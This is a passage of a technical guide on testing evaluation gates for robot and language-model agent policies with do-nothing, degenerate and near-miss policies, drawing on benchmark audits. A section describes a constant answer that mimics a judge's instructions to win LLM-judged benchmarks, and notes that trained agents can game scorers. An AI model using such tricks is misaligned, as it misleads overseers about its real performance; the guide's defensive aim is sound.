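NaN can also make a verdict depend on the order of the episodes. Suppose a gate takes the highest ratio in any episode and rejects the policy if it is above 0.10:

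```python
nan = float("nan")
max([0.30, nan])    # 0.3, so the policy fails
max([nan, 0.30])    # nan, so the policy passes
```

Python's `max` function keeps the first value unless it finds a greater one, and no number counts as greater than NaN. In the second line, the first episode's ratio is undefined, so `max` returns NaN even though a later ratio is three times the limit.

*Disallow orderring comparison to NaN*, a message to a Python mailing list, argues that this behaviour causes real errors, including searches that never finish because of one NaN in the data. It also mentions that programmers avoiding NaN often represent missing data with a number such as 1e300 (a 1 followed by 300 zeros). In a gate, that number would fail any sensible ceiling and pass any sensible floor. Using zero instead would have the opposite effect, which is worse for a gate made mostly of ceilings.

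### Empty lists and missing episodes

A gate can also accept a policy because it has nothing to check. Suppose every successful placement must take no more than 45 seconds:

```python
times = []    # no successful placements
all(t <= 45 for t in times)    # True
```

Python's `all` returns true if every element is true or if there are no elements, according to the official description quoted in Schiessl's *The Built-In all() Function*. The function looks for a false element, and as *Python's all()* from Real Python explains, an empty list doesn't contain one. In *any(), all() and empty iterable*, Hettinger (2009) wrote that he had put equivalent code in the documentation partly to make this behaviour explicit.

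John O'Hagan reported "surprising false positives" from `all` on a mailing list, and Zarrabeitia Gomez (2009) replied that the function follows the usual rule in logic, under which a statement about every member of a set is true if the set is empty. By that rule, "every part the arm placed arrived on time" is true if the arm placed no parts. The code is correct to return true, but that result is no evidence that the arm works.

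Totals have a similar problem. In Python, the sum of an empty list is 0, so if a contact sensor records nothing because its cable is loose, the arm appears to have made no contacts. Averages can hide how little data they are based on. The data-analysis library pandas skips missing values by default when calculating a mean. If the idle-motion ratio is undefined in 199 episodes and 0.04 in the last, the mean is 0.04, even though it comes from a single episode.

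Some scoring code gives full marks when there is nothing to compare. In tests by Grynets and colleagues, an empty database migration outscored a real agent, partly because one metric scored two empty outputs as a perfect match.

The same problem can affect the whole gate if a team runs it as a set of automated tests. The Python test runner pytest returns an error code when it finds no tests. Python's built-in unittest reported success in that case until version 3.12, and Go's test command still does so for a package without test files. Depending on the test runner, a misspelt folder name could therefore block a release or silently switch off the gate.

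### Metrics that leave out unsuccessful episodes

Researchers often calculate a metric over only some episodes. Yao and colleagues measured navigation time only in episodes where the robot reached its goal, and social distance (the robot's distance from the nearest person) only when the robot was in someone's way. They measured path length and the share of time spent in people's way over all episodes. A do-nothing policy would therefore have no navigation time, and its path length would be zero, the best possible score.

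One of the older methods they tested steers a robot as if people repelled it. These are its results beside those of one version of SoNIC, in a test where the simulated people moved by the same repulsion rule:

| Measure | Repulsion method | SoNIC |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | 12.1% | 99.0% |
| Timed out | 81.2% | 0% |
| Collided | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of time in people's way | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Navigation time, successful episodes only | 29.8 s | 18.2 s |
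| Path length, all episodes | 40.6 m | 25.1 m |

A gate that capped time in people's way at 2% would accept the robot that reached its goal in about one episode in eight and reject the one that nearly always did. The weaker robot covered about 40 metres per episode, but it still benefited from a metric that ignores whether a robot reaches its goal.

Its navigation time is misleading too. The average of 29.8 seconds comes from only 151 of 1,250 episodes. If each timeout counted as the full 50 seconds, the average over successes and timeouts would be about 47 seconds. Only the first average would meet a 35-second ceiling.

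Researchers can have good reasons to leave out failures. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) calculated all their measures of comfort around people over successful episodes only. They argue that failed episodes are often shorter and end abruptly, which distorts measures such as minimum distance, and that separate rates for success, collisions and timeouts already cover the failures. This makes sense in a research paper that reports all these figures together, but a gate that used only the comfort measures would not account for failures.

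Their own results show how much this can matter. In a simulated corridor, they compared a robot trained with no reward for considerate behaviour with one penalised for closing in on people at speed. The second robot had a lower success rate (59% instead of 72%) and collided in more episodes (37% instead of 27%). Yet it scored better on all five comfort measures, although the difference in jerk was tiny. Its average minimum distance was 0.35 metres instead of 0.16, and it spent 2.6% of the time within 0.25 metres of a person instead of 6.4%. Episodes that end in a collision don't count towards the minimum distance, so the extra collisions couldn't lower that average.

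A weak policy may also succeed mainly in easy episodes, which makes its average look better. When Soualhi and colleagues restricted how far and how widely their robots could see, several of the less successful versions stayed farther from people. They suggest that those robots had met less crowded situations.

Software for testing language-model agents involves the same choice. *Gates*, a documentation page from the agent-tools company Letta, describes a system that gives a sample (one test case) a score of 0.0 if it ends in an error. Teams can set a threshold for `avg_score_total`, which includes those zeros, or for `avg_score_attempted`, which leaves the errors out. If 90 of 100 samples end in errors and the other ten score 0.9 each, the total average is 0.09 and the attempted average is 0.90. A minimum threshold of 0.80 would reject the agent if applied to the total average but accept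 it if applied to the attempted average.

Most of Letta's examples use plain `avg_score`. The page describes this as an average across all samples, which suggests that it includes errors, but doesn't specify whether it matches either of the other two. A team that relies on it should run a test with a deliberate error to see how the score changes.

Letta's *Understanding results* defines "attempted" samples as those that finished without an error. An agent that returns an empty answer has therefore attempted the sample, and its score depends on the grader. If every sample ends in an error, the attempted average is 0/0, and neither page explains what the gate does then.

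Counting errors as zero is cautious only when a higher score is better. Letta's gates also allow ceilings, for example on a score for unnecessary detail, where each error would lower the average and make the agent look more concise. An agent that crashed on every sample would have a total average of zero and pass any ceiling.

Amazon Web Services has an evaluation service that calculates its average score from only the sessions it managed to evaluate. It reports the number of failed sessions separately, so a gate based only on the average would not account for them. The service also evaluates at most 500 sessions per job and ignores the older ones, so the denominator may be smaller than the team expects.

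### Missing data counted as failure

Treating missing data as zero can also be unfair to a policy. In Letta's example of an errored sample, the connection timed out during grading, so the sample gets 0.0 even though the agent may have answered correctly.

Grynets and colleagues describe a larger case. Their agent translated database code from Oracle's dialect to PostgreSQL's in small units, which the test software checked one by one. During an outage, the software couldn't reach the language model's provider and recorded 109 units as failed translations, although the model had not attempted them. An unplugged sensor that produces a contact count of zero causes the same error in the opposite direction. In both cases, the software treats missing data as a definite result.

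They then added a verdict of "inconclusive" for units affected by equipment or network faults. A separate verdict, "blocked", covers units the agent never tried because something they depended on had failed. To distinguish an outage from a real decline in the model, they check the provider's service status and whether the failed calls used any tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. A call that never reached the model would normally have used none.

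They also check for outages and faults in the test software before they look for faults in the model. A broken test can look like almost any fault in the model, so starting with the model risks a long search for a problem that isn't there. In their case, one test input crashed the database that checked the translations, which left two to four units per run untried.

Although a false failure doesn't let a bad policy through, it can lead engineers to retrain a policy that works. If false failures happen often, engineers may start to override the gate, even when it is right.

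### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A gate should print every metric's numerator and denominator beside the result. A reader can easily mistake "0.00" for careful work, but "0 seconds idle out of 0 seconds of movement" is hard to misread that way. Grynets and colleagues print both numbers, and in one of their tests this made clear that only 284 of 1,448 translated pieces had run in the new database, when a reader might have assumed that 1,330 had. The software must also check what these fields contain. Theirs once accepted a blank space as a denominator because it checked only that the field contained something. When a metric has no value, their design calls for the words "not measured" instead of a zero or an empty graph.

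An undefined value should never lead to a pass. Whether it should lead to a fail or to an inconclusive result depends on the cause, as in this check for a ceiling:

```python
def check_ceiling(numerator, denominator, ceiling, data_complete):
    if not data_complete:
        return "inconclusive"
    if denominator == 0:
        return "fail"
    if numerator / denominator <= ceiling:
        return "pass"
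    return "fail"
```

If the log is complete and the arm placed no parts, contacts per part is undefined because the policy did no work, so the function returns a fail. If part of the log is missing, nobody knows what the policy did, so the function returns "inconclusive". The last comparison tests the condition for passing, so any NaN that reaches it also leads to a fail.

Some denominators are outside the policy's control. If a gate measures the robot's distance from people during close encounters and nobody comes near the robot, the value is undefined because the test included no such encounters. The team should report that metric as inconclusive and add episodes in which people approach the robot.

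A few lost episodes don't have to make the whole test inconclusive. Suppose at least 85% of 200 episodes must be free of unwanted contacts, and a power cut wipes the records of ten. The team can work out the result twice, once as if all ten had contained a contact and once as if none had:

| Contact-free episodes among the 190 recorded | If all ten had a contact | If none did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
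| 171 | 85.5% | 90.5% | pass |
| 165 | 82.5% | 87.5% | inconclusive |
| 155 | 77.5% | 82.5% | fail |

This works for percentages because each lost episode can change the result by only a fixed amount. It doesn't work for an average number of contacts, because a lost episode could have contained any number of them. But if the recorded episodes alone contain more contacts than the gate allows for the whole test, the policy has failed whatever happened in the lost ones.

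The third verdict creates a loophole, because a policy that crashes its own software also destroys data and may never fail if the team repeats every such episode. Crashes and timeouts that the policy causes should count as failures. Only outside faults, such as a broken camera or an unreachable provider, justify a repeat. The command logs described earlier help to distinguish outside faults from those the policy causes.

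The team should check every episode for such faults, including the successful ones. If engineers check only after a bad result, they will excuse and rerun some failed episodes but keep every successful one, so the policy's score will rise with each round of reruns.

The release system also has to proceed only on a pass. Letta's software returns exit code 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, and many release systems check only whether the code is zero. An inconclusive result therefore needs a nonzero code and a message telling engineers to repeat the test before they change the policy.

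## Running do-nothing and other degenerate policies through the gate

Engineers can calculate what a do-nothing policy should score from the metrics' formulas, but bugs in the evaluation software may produce a different score. They should therefore also build a do-nothing policy, run it through the gate and confirm that it fails.

### How to run the test

1. Write down the value each metric should give, using the zero-activity table.
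2. Build the do-nothing policy with the same interface as a real candidate. For a robot arm, it commands the arm to hold its current position at every step. For a language-model agent, it returns an empty answer without calling any tools.
3. Run it on every test episode, using the same logging, scoring code and release script as for real candidates.
4. Require a verdict of "fail" and compare each metric with the value written down earlier.
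5. Run a known-good solution through the same gate and require a "pass".
6. Repeat both runs whenever anyone changes a metric, a threshold, the set of episodes or the evaluation software.

In code, the two requirements take two lines:

```python
assert run_gate(DoNothing(), all_episodes) == "fail"
assert run_gate(KnownGood(), all_episodes) == "pass"
```

An "inconclusive" verdict stops this code with an error, as it should. The engineers should also check why the do-nothing policy failed. If the gate rejected it only because its log file had the wrong format, the run did not test the thresholds. A robot policy that sends no commands at all is worth running separately, but the software may treat it as a crash, so that run mainly tests how the gate handles crashes.

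Using the complete evaluation software matters because parts that each work correctly can fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while testing agents on τ-bench, where an agent serves customers by reading and changing a database. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and carries out a reference solution to determine the correct final contents. The function returned the correct score but left the reference solution's data in place. Chen's software scored each episode separately after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

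Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 episodes on a clean database. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agent with the highest recorded success rate dropped to third out of four. The benchmark's own software reads the score only once and was unaffected, so a do-nothing run in that software would not have revealed the problem.

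The test usually takes few resources. A do-nothing language-model agent never calls a model, and the robot arm's 200 episodes take 3 hours 20 minutes, so a team can run them overnight. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty software services, runs both a scripted repair and a do-nothing agent in every experiment. On all 17 tasks it lists, the scripted repair scored 1.0 and the do-nothing agent scored 0.0. If a later change broke one of the checks, the next experiment would probably reveal it.

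A do-nothing policy can fail the gate overall and still pass individual episodes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. An empty run received full marks on 23 of them, because the reference solution also left the database unchanged and the scorer checked nothing else. The team should list every episode that the do-nothing policy passes and find out why. The episode may be a hold case, in which the right response is to stop, refuse or change nothing. If not, the task may have been complete from the start, or the scorer may be faulty.

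### The degenerate-agent check

Grynets and colleagues test individual metrics in a similar way, before they publish a metric as a headline result or use it to tune a system. In their degenerate-agent check, *f*(*a*₀) is the do-nothing agent's score and *f*(*a*ᵣ) is the score of a reference agent that attempts the task. A metric is admissible as a headline result only if

*f*(*a*₀) + ε ≤ *f*(*a*ᵣ), where ε > 0.

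The margin ε should be larger than the difference chance could produce between two runs. The formula assumes that a higher score is better, so the two policies swap places in it for a metric such as idle motion, where lower is better. On the original robot gate, the do-nothing policy beats the working policy on all three metrics, so none of them is admissible as a headline result. The engineers can still keep them as ceilings.

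Grynets and colleagues adopted the rule after finding that their own metrics were misleading. One headline metric in their Oracle-to-PostgreSQL migration was behavioural fidelity, the similarity between the printed output of a translated unit and Oracle's output for the original. The scoring code gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units, so a migration with no code in it scored 1.0 on those 11. Its average over the 20 units would be 0.55 even if it scored zero on the other nine.

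Another metric recorded whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. An empty migration presumably did well on this too, because it contained nothing to reject. When Grynets and colleagues scored the empty migration, it beat their agent on every headline metric they had published until then.

The acceptance metric also rewarded code that did nothing useful. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the tables and functions it refers to exist, so an agent could improve its score by wrapping statements in a function. About 78% of the "ok" verdicts were uninformative for this reason. By this metric, the agent's translations appeared 6.15 percentage points worse than the reference translations. Among verdicts where PostgreSQL had checked whether those tables and functions existed, the gap was 0.45 points, which could easily be chance.

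Tuning the agent to raise acceptance would therefore have taught it to hide statements inside functions. It could also have penalised real improvements. When the team taught the agent how Oracle handles a query that finds no data, acceptance fell. Two translations that had silently returned an empty value now correctly raised the same error as Oracle.

### Policies that act without doing the task

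A metric can pass the degenerate-agent check and still be a poor measure of the task. The number of contacts with the part is zero for a motionless arm and at least one for an arm that places the part, so it is admissible. But an arm that taps the part 20 times scores higher than one that picks it up once. A team should therefore also test a few policies that do something but don't finish the task:

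| Policy | Robot arm | Language-model agent | Fault if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always moves down | Always replies "Done" | The gate accepts one response to every situation |
| Random action | Sends random commands | Picks tools and answers at random | Luck is enough to pass |
| Stops midway | Lifts the part and holds it | Omits the last required step | The gate doesn't check completion |
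| Repeats first step | Grips and releases the part | Looks up the same record repeatedly | The gate counts activity as progress |

Suppose the engineers add a floor of one contact with the part per episode to the robot gate, to reject the do-nothing policy. The idle-motion ceiling is still 0.10, and the gate still allows at most 0.20 unwanted contacts and 5 messages per episode. These figures are illustrative:

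| Policy | Idle-motion ratio | Unwanted contacts | Messages | Contacts with the part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail |
| Always moves down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| Random commands | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | fail |
| Lifts the part and holds it | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | pass |
| Grips and releases the part | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | pass |
| Known-good controller | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | pass |

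The new floor rejects the do-nothing policy, but three policies that never place a part still pass. One of them ignores its camera completely.

Running a policy that always takes the same action can also show that the gate measures some other part of the system. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested agents that handle booking requests. In one setup, a separate filter blocked any booking that its records marked as breaking a rule. A policy that tried to book every request scored 1.00 with one version of the records and 0.99 with another. The paper concludes that the score in this setup measured the accuracy of the filter's records rather than the agent's obedience to the rules.

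A random policy's success rate depends on how many answers are possible and how many attempts the test allows. With four possible answers and one attempt, it succeeds 25% of the time. With three independent attempts, it succeeds 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of the time, so a floor of 50% would accept it. The team should run it with several random seeds. Random commands can damage a physical robot's equipment, so the team should run the policy in simulation or with strict limits on speed and force.

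To make a policy that stops midway, a team can cut the end off a known-good solution, but the shortened version may still do the whole job. Zhang and colleagues took reference scripts from two benchmarks of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, and removed the last line of each that appeared to have an effect. On Terminal-Bench, 15 of 32 shortened scripts still passed the official tests, as did 13 of 28 on TB-Science. Many of those that passed had lost only a printed message or a check and were still correct. A person therefore has to confirm that a shortened solution is incomplete before treating a pass as a fault in the gate.

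### A solution that must pass

A gate that rejects everything would reject every degenerate policy, so a known-good solution is also needed to show that passing is possible. For the robot arm, this could be a scripted controller or a person operating the arm remotely. If the known-good solution fails, a ceiling may be too strict, a sensor may be broken or the task may be impossible within the time limit.

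Reference solutions fail surprisingly often, even on published benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench on their computers, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks, ten more gave no verdict, and one task's environment wouldn't build. They attributed these failures to their own installation and excluded all 33 tasks. Harbor's *running terminal bench*, the instructions for the benchmark's official software, tells users to run the reference solutions to check that the software is installed correctly.

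Testing a scorer with one correct solution may not be enough, because the scorer can accept that solution and reject others that are equally good. In one of Chen's tests, a scorer that required an exact match passed the reference solution, and only a correct answer with a different accepted spelling exposed the fault. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in MCP-Atlas, where the same language model judges all 500 tasks. On 47 of them, it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer. For the robot arm, a team could add a controller that approaches the part from the other side, or one that works more slowly but still finishes in time.

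The reference solution can also contain its author's mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions named one file of heart recordings while the reference solution read another. Running the reference solution would not reveal the mismatch, since it never used the file in the instructions. A person who has seen only the instructions could find it by trying to solve the task. Tu and colleagues instead had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. They found 12 defects in the benchmark ScienceAgentBench, and its authors confirmed all 12. A full audit of 50 tasks in a separate benchmark cost less than $15.

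### What benchmarks do about trivial agents

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned several of these precautions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They recommend an automatic reference solver to show that each task is set up correctly. The expected answer should be hard to guess, and the expected final state should be complex enough that random or trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. They also advise developers to report suitable baselines and investigate odd results in pilot tests. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

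"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. In seven, the tasks had flaws, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements, and in seven the scoring didn't reliably identify success. On τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the time. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply to questions whose expected answer was "N/A".

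The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One task required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed in mock runs that agents passed this task every time. The agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the website. Blocking that route lowered their success rate by 10%.

Some projects routinely do both basic runs. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing Terminal-Bench tasks, requires a "NOP" check, in which a task's tests must fail when there is no solution, and an "Oracle" check with the reference solution. Both checks run automatically on each task. They seem to work well against pure inaction, since Zhang and colleagues found that a do-nothing run failed on all 33 Terminal-Bench tasks they could use and all 39 TB-Science tasks.

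Another approach is to set the do-nothing score to zero. Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of competitions for software that manages a simulated electricity grid. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the accompanying software includes a Do-Nothing Agent that leaves the grid unchanged and scores 0. A positive score therefore means an agent did better than leaving the grid alone. This is a meaningful comparison because a grid can keep running for some time without adjustments. The organisers also supplied a stronger baseline, an expert system that scored 25. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that about 15 participants beat it on one track and roughly half as many on the other.

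A team can rescale its own results in a similar way. If the do-nothing policy scores *s*₀ and the known-good solution scores *s*ᵣ, a candidate with score *s* gets

(*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*ᵣ − *s*₀).

Suppose the do-nothing policy passes 30% of episodes, the known-good solution passes all of them, and a candidate passes 44%. The candidate's rescaled score is (44 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 20%, which better shows how little it adds to doing nothing.

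Rescaling doesn't fix the test, however. The candidate might have stood still in every hold case and completed 20% of the remaining episodes, or acted in every hold case and completed 63% of the rest. Both policies pass 44% of episodes and get the same rescaled score, but they need different fixes.

### Constant answers that fool a language-model judge

The simplest degenerate policies may fail a test that a more carefully designed one can pass. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which give the same answer to every question, on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge chooses between a model's answer and a reference answer, ordinary constant replies won less than 1% of comparisons, even when they claimed to meet all the criteria. A team that tried only those replies would have wrongly concluded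 that the benchmark was safe.

Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. It led the judge to compare two fake, empty answers instead of the real ones. This answer achieved a win rate of 76.8% after AlpacaEval's adjustment for answer length. They added a prefix and improved it by trying random changes and keeping those that worked best on a different, public set of questions. The final version produced these results:

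| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The judge was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the figures don't show how easily the same answer would fool a current one. Zheng and colleagues called for defences against cheating on benchmarks, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist later required judges to resist adversarial inputs. Training a policy against a language-model judge can also produce answers that fool it, without anyone designing them. A team that uses a judge in its gate should therefore test the gate with some constant answers that contain fake instructions or a fake verdict, and should check the result directly where it can.

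### Solutions that are almost right

A gate that rejects obviously bad policies may still miss small failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this with near-misses, which they made by removing one step from a correct solution or changing one value slightly. On 33 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, the scorer rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss. On those tasks, it rejected an average of 53% of near-misses.

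They also found that the official tests for nine of the 72 Terminal-Bench and TB-Science tasks accepted output that broke one of the task's requirements, even though the do-nothing run failed all 72. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, a solution with one block of changes missing got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. A scorer in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, graded a medical survival analysis by searching the program's text for five patterns. It accepted a program that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

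For the robot arm, useful near-misses include leaving the part just outside the tray, placing it upside down if its orientation matters, and placing it in the 61st second. Each should fail because of the requirement it breaks. If the gate accepts one, either the gate lacks a check or the requirement doesn't matter and the team should remove it from the task description.

Some faults lie in the tools that a policy uses. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent asks to change a record, the software reports that the change was made but leaves the record as it was. The benchmark's developers documented this simplification, but the agent never sees the documentation, and the scorer treats the software's reply as evidence of success. A do-nothing agent makes no request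 and would presumably fail, while an agent that makes the correct request passes, so running both would not reveal the fault. Comparing the records before and after an episode scored as successful would reveal it.

Larger audits suggest that faulty tests are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure includes ambiguous instructions and missing software as well as tests that accept trivially wrong output, so it doesn't estimate how often a do-nothing policy would pass. The auditing agent also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, it missed 7 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently.

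### The comparison with mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to check whether a set of tests can detect a fault. They introduce one into a program and rerun the tests. In a drastic version, they delete the body of a function, so that it returns nothing or a fixed value. If every test still passes, none of them depends on what the function does. Running a do-nothing policy through a gate is the same experiment, with the policy as the function and the gate as the set of tests. Near-misses correspond to the smaller faults of ordinary mutation testing, such as changing a plus sign to a minus.

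Engineers can also introduce faults into the gate. On τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues deleted one check from a task's scorer and looked for a trial solution whose verdict changed. If no verdict changed, they could not tell from those solutions whether the check worked. On the robot gate above, removing the floor on contacts with the part lets the do-nothing policy pass, so the trial policies test that floor. Removing any single ceiling changes no verdict, because the random policy still exceeds another ceiling and falls below the floor. To test the message ceiling, the engineers need a policy that places the part correctly but sends 60 messages per episode. For each of the other two ceilings, they need a policy that exceeds only that ceiling.

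Chen applied this method to scoring software on a larger scale, testing 21 faulty versions of a scorer in each of three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, a separate test confirmed that the faulty scorer behaved differently from the original, and Chen's eight checks caught 54 of those. One check required the scorer to reject both an agent that did nothing and an agent that stated the right answers without making the required changes. No other check caught any of the scorers that always returned a pass or any that ignored the database. All three misses came from the same faulty version, which suppressed its own error messages. Chen wrote all the faults, so 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of what share of unknown faults the checks would find.

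## Adding minimum activity and maximum stopping time

A gate that a do-nothing policy passes needs at least one limit that inaction breaks. Engineers can set an activity floor, which is a minimum amount of task-related activity per episode. They can also cap the stop fraction, which is the share of an episode that the policy spends stationary or silent. Either limit should reject a robot that never moves, but a badly chosen threshold can make both useless, and passing them doesn't prove that the robot did its job.

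### Formulas for stopping and activity

To measure stopping, engineers have to choose a speed threshold *v*₀ and a minimum duration τ. A stop is an unbroken period of at least τ during which the speed stays below *v*₀. If an episode lasts *T* seconds and contains stops of lengths *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

stop fraction = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *T*.

Suppose τ is 1 second and a robot arm pauses for 4 seconds, 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds in a 40-second episode. The last pause is too short to count, so the stop fraction is 6/40, or 0.15. An arm that never moves has a stop fraction of 1. Because inaction makes this metric worse, a ceiling on it can reject a do-nothing policy, unlike a ceiling on contacts or jerk. Measurement should end when the policy completes the task. Otherwise, an arm that places its part in 20 seconds and rests for the remaining 40 would score 0.67.

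An activity floor requires *A* ≥ *a*, where *A* is the activity in one episode and *a* is greater than zero. For a robot that has to reach a goal, *A* could be the reduction in its distance from the goal,

*A* = *d*(0) − *d*(*T*),

where *d*(*t*) is the distance at time *t*. It could also be metres travelled or the number of subtasks completed.

The gate should check both limits in each episode and require that, say, 95% of episodes meet them, because an average can hide episodes in which the policy never moves.

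For a language-model agent, a stop is a gap of at least τ between outputs. A slow tool or an overloaded model provider can cause such a gap, so the log should record those delays separately. A ceiling on the stop fraction won't catch an agent that returns an empty answer after 0.1 seconds, because that gap is shorter than τ and the stop fraction is therefore 0. Only an activity floor, such as a minimum number of required tool calls, would reject it.

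### Sensor jitter and the speed threshold

The sensor fluctuations that can distort the idle-motion ratio can also make a motionless arm appear to move. Suppose a sensor reads the position of the arm's gripper along one axis 100 times per second, with a random error of up to 0.1 mm in either direction. Two successive readings can differ by 0.2 mm even if the gripper is still, which over 0.01 seconds gives an apparent speed of 20 mm/s.

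With a speed threshold of 5 mm/s, about 44% of these apparent speeds would count as stationary if the errors are independent and evenly spread. But a 1-second stop requires 100 stationary readings in a row, which will practically never happen. The motionless arm therefore gets a stop fraction of 0 instead of 1 and passes any ceiling on that fraction.

The same errors can satisfy a minimum activity requirement. When the arm is still, successive readings of the gripper's position differ by 0.067 mm on average. Over the 6,000 readings in a 60-second episode, these differences add up to 0.4 metres of apparent travel, so an arm that never moved would pass a 0.3-metre minimum.

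Comparing positions half a second apart reduces the highest false speed to 0.4 mm/s, but the threshold still matters. In the illustrative table below, the working policy finishes in 40 seconds, including 10 seconds of careful alignment at 4 mm/s and a 2-second pause. The creeping policy drifts at 3 mm/s for the full 60 seconds without reaching the part. The minimum duration is 1 second, and the stop fractions are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

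| Policy | Threshold 0.1 mm/s | Threshold 1 mm/s | Threshold 5 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Creeping | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Working | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With a ceiling of 0.25, all three policies pass at the lowest threshold because it is below the level of the jitter. Only the do-nothing policy fails at the middle threshold. At the highest threshold all three fail, including the working policy, because its careful alignment counts as stopping. Raising the ceiling to 0.40 at the highest threshold would give the right verdict on all three, so engineers should choose the threshold and the ceiling together.

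The minimum duration causes similar problems. If τ is 1 second, an arm that twitches every 0.9 seconds never stops long enough to count. If τ is 0.05 seconds, the brief pause when an arm reverses direction may count as a stop.

Engineers can measure the jitter by running the do-nothing policy on the real robot, since a simulator may give perfectly steady readings. They can also recalculate the stop fraction with *v*₀ and τ halved and doubled. If this changes whether a policy passes, they should watch recordings of that policy before trusting the gate.

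### Rules that researchers use

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends several metrics for robots that move among people, including stalled time, the number of seconds for which the robot's speed stays within a given threshold. This metric detects a robot that freezes in front of a crowd, even if the robot later recovers and reaches its goal, but misses one that circles or drives the wrong way. It also counts legitimate waiting, such as stopping to let someone pass.

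Another of their metrics, failure to progress, counts how often a robot goes a given period without getting closer to its goal. This detects circling and driving away as well as standing still. But a robot may have to move away from its goal to get round a wall, and a metric based on straight-line distance would count that detour as a failure. Measuring distance along the shortest drivable route avoids most such errors. Francis and colleagues list distance and time thresholds as parameters of both metrics, and advise researchers to choose values that suit the setting and to report them.

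*FLUX* (Gong, Zhong et al., 2026) introduces a navigation benchmark, DynBench, which treats a robot as stuck if it moves less than 0.1 metres for more than 2 seconds. This threshold is an average speed of 0.05 m/s, a tenth of the robot's maximum. If the software measures how far the robot's body has moved, the rule detects a robot spinning on the spot. It misses one that creeps along at 0.06 m/s, which would cover only about 7 metres before the 120-second time limit. The rule can also be too strict, because the benchmark ends an episode as soon as a robot is stuck. A robot that waits 3 seconds for a pedestrian therefore fails to reach its goal.

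Some rules check only that the policy gets started. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated car to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind other vehicles. The car had 7,500 time steps to finish, but an episode ended with a penalty if it hadn't driven 3 metres within 500 steps. This detects a car that never sets off and avoids running most of its episode. The car could only accelerate or brake, so it couldn't cover the 3 metres by circling.

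The rule doesn't detect a car that stops after driving 3 metres. Grabowsky and colleagues trained the car while hiding some of the surrounding vehicles from its view. When they hid a vehicle ahead of it during testing, it either collided or waited until time ran out. A car that waited that long must have driven 3 metres, because otherwise the episode would have ended at step 500. Requiring 3 metres in every 500 steps would catch long waits, but a car that only just met this minimum would still not finish. It would cover 45 metres by the time limit, and finishing requires an average of 10 metres per 500 steps.

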